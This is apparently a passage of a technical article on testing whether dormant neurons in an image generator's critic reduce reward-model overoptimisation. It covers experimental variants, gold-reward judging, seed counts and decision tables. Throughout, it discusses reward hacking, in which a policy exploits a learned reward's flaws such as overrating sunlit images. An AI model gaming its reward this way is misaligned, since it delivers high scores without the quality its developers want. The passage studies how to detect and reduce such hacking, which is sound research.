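Extra rewards help only if they have different flaws. If two reward models both overrate sunlit images by one point, their average does too, and the generator can exploit it just as easily. If one model overrates them and the other underrates them by the same amount, the errors cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models, showing that combining good reward models reduces reward hacking but that the hacking persists when the models share errors.

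*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to correct a single reward. The method keeps the reward model frozen and learns a correction to the features that model extracts from images. Applying this correction during training offsets the reward model's preference for certain styles. The paper also introduces a benchmark that measures how varied the images are, which can reveal a collapse into one style even when the learned reward is high.

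## How to test the claim on a new system and decide what to do

The image study changed several other things when it reset dormant neurons, so it didn't isolate the effect of those neurons, and neither did later research on learned rewards. A developer with a critic and a learned reward can isolate it by training several versions of the same system that differ only in what happens to the critic's neurons.

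### Seven versions of the critic

A plain ReLU critic and a threshold of 0 make the best starting point, because every dormant neuron is then dead. The versions are:

- No change: the critic trains as usual.
- Zero-weight reset: dormant neurons get new incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as in ReDo.
- Random-weight reset: dormant neurons get new incoming weights and random outgoing weights.
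- Deletion: the code permanently removes dormant neurons.
- Live reset: the code picks live neurons at random and resets them, with outgoing weights of zero.
- Narrow critic: each hidden layer has half as many neurons as were still live at the end of a trial run with no change.
- Noise: the code adds random amounts to the live neurons' weights, which disturbs the forecasts as much as a random-weight reset would.

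Sokar and colleagues tried several of these treatments on game-playing agents, but they measured game scores, not overoptimisation.

The live reset should affect as many neurons in each layer as the zero-weight reset does. That number changes during training, because reviving dormant neurons leaves fewer to revive at the next reset. Each live-reset run can therefore use the neuron counts from the zero-weight run with the same random seed.

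The noise must also be matched to the reset. At each reset time, the code makes a temporary copy of the critic, applies a random-weight reset to the copy, and measures how far its forecasts move on a fixed batch of images. If they move by 0.4 points on average, for example, the code scales the noise until the real critic's forecasts also move by 0.4 points.

Reset neurons can also take oversized steps under AdamW. To prevent this, the code can set each one's running average of squared gradients to the average for live neurons in its layer.

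Setting a reset neuron's outgoing weights to zero doesn't guarantee stable training. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained a simulated ant-like robot for 400 million steps while the friction of the ground changed. With each method that fully resets neurons, more than 40% of runs collapsed, if a collapse is defined as a lasting drop of 4,000 points. The same was true of ordinary training, so resets may not have caused the collapses. But the risk is a good reason to record the critic's forecasts in every version, both immediately after each reset and for several hundred updates afterwards.

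### What each explanation predicts

The table compares each version against making no change. "Worse" means more overoptimisation, or lower true quality at the same learned reward. Each column assumes that only one explanation is correct.

| Version | Less capacity | Disturbance by the reset | Primacy bias in active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-weight reset | Worse | No difference | No difference |
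| Random-weight reset | Worse | Worse | No difference |
| Deletion | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Live reset | Little difference | Worse | Better |
| Narrow critic | Better | No difference | Worse, if low capacity causes the bias |
| Noise | No difference | Worse | No difference |

The zero-weight reset is the most direct test of the regulariser claim, because it adds working neurons without changing the forecasts at the moment of the reset. If the random-weight reset does harm and the zero-weight reset doesn't, the disturbance is the more likely cause, and the noise should do about as much harm. If the zero-weight reset does some harm and the random-weight reset does more, both capacity and disturbance probably matter.

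Deleting the dead neurons is a check on the experiment itself. They contribute nothing to a plain ReLU critic, so removing them should make no difference. Any difference comes from chance or a programming error. Some chance variation will remain even if two runs share a seed, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable.

Results from the narrow critic are harder to interpret because it starts with fewer neurons. In many game-playing and robot-control agents, a network's own predictions also form part of its training targets, so a smaller network produces worse targets. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) separated these effects with a passive critic, an extra network that learns from the main network's targets. Poor targets from a small main network did more damage than a small passive critic.

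The critic in the image study learned from a frozen reward model, so its size didn't affect its targets. Passive critics would still be useful there, because a developer could train passive copies of all seven versions on images from a single policy. Any difference in their predictions would then come from the critics, not the images. If the capacity explanation is right, the zero-weight reset should make the passive critic better at predicting the reward model's mistakes.

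### Measuring true quality

Identifying the learned reward's mistakes requires a more accurate judge. The developer can use the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model is the judge and a smaller one, trained on the large model's labels, is the learned reward. Once the two scores are on the same scale, the difference between them is the smaller model's error.

Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and set aside a tenth of the comparisons to check the smaller models. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A useful test needs a reward model that does clearly better than chance but still has errors the policy can exploit.

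The gold reward can be wrong too, so people should also judge a sample of images. They can compare two images for the same prompt, one from each version, without knowing which is which. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as its gold standard for language models. Using GPT-4 is cheaper than collecting human ratings, but it still measures agreement with a model.

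### Comparing at equal learned reward

Versions that learn at different speeds reach different stages of overoptimisation after the same number of epochs. These invented results compare making no change with using zero-weight resets. All scores start at zero.

| Epochs | Learned reward, no change | Gold reward, no change | Learned reward, resets | Gold reward, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
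| 100 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

After 150 epochs, the gold reward is 0.60 for the unmodified version and 0.20 for the version with resets. Someone comparing them at this point would conclude that resets make overoptimisation worse and that the dormant neurons had been protecting the policy.

But the policy with resets has learned faster and gone further past its peak gold reward. It reaches a learned reward of 3.0 after 100 epochs, with a gold reward of 0.75. The policy without resets reaches the same learned reward after 150 epochs, with a gold reward of 0.60. At a learned reward of 2.0, the gold reward is also higher with resets, at 0.90 compared with 0.80. In this example, resets reduce overoptimisation, and the developer only needs to stop training earlier.

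The developer should fix the levels for comparison before the main runs and report any run that never reaches them. Leaving out failed runs would make an unstable version look better than it is. Scores can also jump between neighbouring checkpoints, so averaging several helps. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the scores of individual DQN runs still varied considerably over the last 20 checkpoints.

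Comparing the two versions again, at equal distance from the starting model, can show why they differ. If one version has a lower gold reward at equal learned reward but the same gold reward at equal distance, it has drifted further to reach the same learned reward, perhaps because its updates are noisier. If its gold reward is lower in both comparisons, extra drift can't be the whole explanation.

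Distance from the starting model shouldn't be the only basis for comparison. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from that model than best-of-n sampling did for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the learned nor the true reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

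### How many runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the field, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". The developer should run all seven versions on the same set of seeds. Each seed then gives every version the same prompts and initial noise, and the same starting weights where the networks have the same shape. Subtracting the unchanged version's result from each of the others, seed by seed, cancels some of the variation between runs. Robine and colleagues used such paired differences because some of their task sequences were much harder than others, and could measure a gain of 0.99 percentage points with an uncertainty of only 0.05.

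For n pairs of runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

average difference ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t depends on n. Suppose ten pairs of runs give the average difference of 0.15 from the example, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With t = 2.26, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24. The experiment makes six comparisons with no change, which gives chance six opportunities to produce a false result. A standard correction, named after Bonferroni, raises t to 3.36 and widens the interval to between 0.02 and 0.28.

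Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs in advance. For a single paired comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, a common approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 · (s/δ)² + 2

With s = 0.12, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 14 seeds, and detecting 0.05 takes about 48. Correcting for six comparisons raises both seed counts. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrapped intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the results, could be unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds. It compared many algorithms across many tasks, so that threshold may not apply to paired runs of one system, but narrow intervals from five or ten seeds may still be unreliable.

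Seven versions with 14 seeds each would take 98 runs. A smaller plan is to start with three versions (no change, the zero-weight reset and the random-weight reset) and estimate s from a few pilot runs. The other versions are worth running if either reset makes a difference.

### Repeating the test at other thresholds

The developer should count dormant neurons at several thresholds, such as 0, 0.01 and 0.1, using a fixed set of images from all stages of denoising.

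Repeating the resets at a threshold of 0.1 shows whether the result also holds for neurons that are weak but not dead. The predictions are less clear here, because deleting these neurons changes the forecasts and may remove some that are still learning. In three of the four hidden layers that *PRIME* examined, more neurons had low activations than had low gradients throughout training. If the resets cause harm at 0.1 but not at 0, they could be removing useful weak neurons.

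### From results to decisions

Before the main runs, the developer should decide how large a loss of gold reward would matter, for example 0.05. If the confidence interval for the change in gold reward runs from −0.20 to 0.10, the reset could still do serious damage, even though the interval includes zero. If it runs from −0.03 to 0.04, any loss is probably too small to matter.

| Result at equal learned reward | Decision |
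|---|---|
| Zero-weight resets do no meaningful harm, and the policy learns faster or reaches a higher gold reward | Reset dormant neurons, with outgoing weights of zero |
| Zero-weight resets do no meaningful harm but bring no benefit | Leave the neurons alone |
| Zero-weight resets do harm, and the narrow critic reduces overoptimisation | Shrink the critic |
| Zero-weight resets do harm, but the narrow critic doesn't help | Leave the neurons alone and look for another cause |
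| Only the versions that disturb the forecasts do harm | Avoid abrupt changes to the critic |
| Live resets reduce overoptimisation | Test regular resets of active neurons, as in TDPO-R |
| The intervals are too wide to tell | Run more seeds before changing the system |

When resets help but cause instability, a partial reset may work better. McCutcheon and colleagues' method moves each neuron's incoming weights part of the way towards new random values and shrinks its outgoing weights by the same fraction. It changes the neurons with the smallest gradients most. None of the method's 15 runs on the ant-like robot collapsed, but that task had no flawed learned reward.

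If lost capacity does protect the policy, choosing a smaller critic is better than waiting for neurons to die, because the developer controls the critic's size from the start, while the number of dead neurons changes during training. The developer should choose the size by testing several widths against the gold reward, since a critic can also be too small. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), language models trained with one small critic did worse than those with a critic as large as the policy, while two small critics together did better.

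A smaller critic can fit the reward at least as closely as a larger one. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gave critics for language models extra information and measured their explained variance, where a score of 1 would mean perfect forecasts. Small critics with this information scored 0.655 and 0.632 on two models, compared with 0.446 and 0.564 for full-sized critics without it. The developer should therefore check the forecasts as well as the number of neurons.

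Shrinking the critic could also preserve the wrong features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller language models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. If a small critic behaves similarly, it may lose subtle information about quality but still score images higher just for being sunlit. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the network the same size but restricts how the critic's weights can change. This lowered the critic's loss and improved performance, but fitting a flawed reward more closely could be a disadvantage.

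Another option is to remove the critic. *WCM* (2026) did this for a robot-control policy by setting all the critic's forecasts to zero. When policies with and without a critic performed similarly in familiar conditions, the one without a critic did better in unfamiliar conditions. This suggests that the critic contributed to overfitting, although the study tested new conditions rather than a learned reward. If a version without a critic does best on the gold reward, the developer doesn't need to manage a critic's dormant neurons.

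### Why a high dormant share isn't evidence of safety

The dormant share is easy to measure, but it can change without any change in what the critic does, which limits its use as a safety indicator. For example, adding 1,000 dead neurons to a critic with 700 live and 300 dead ones would raise the share from 30% to 65% and leave every forecast the same.

The share of dormant neurons also depends on how a network is trained. In the image-classification experiment where ReDo left more neurons dormant than ordinary training did, Robine and colleagues also tested six other methods on the same network design. The method that shrinks the weights and adds noise left 19.5% of neurons dormant, and the other five left no more than 5%. A high learning rate can also make neurons dormant, and it doesn't make a reward model more accurate.

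The share of dormant neurons also depends on architecture. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dormant neurons accumulated in the critics of large dense networks but not in small dense networks. With leaky ReLU, almost no neurons count as dormant at a threshold of 0. A safety limit based on the dormant share would therefore need a different value for each architecture and threshold, and nobody has shown that any such value is safe.

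Even when a very high share of neurons is dormant, the rest can still learn the reward's errors. If 60% of a layer of 1,024 neurons is dormant, about 410 are still active, and a simple error such as a preference for sunlit images may need only one of them. Best-of-n sampling shows that the policy can also exploit that preference without a critic. In the robot-control experiments of Mastikhina and colleagues, critics with more dormant neurons tended to overfit more.

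The dormant share is less well supported as a sign of reward hacking than the policy's gradient, and even the gradient can mislead. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew as reward hacking began, but a broad, flat peak in the reward could hide this sign. A sudden change in the dormant share is still worth investigating, because it may reveal a learning rate that is too high or a shift in the critic's inputs.
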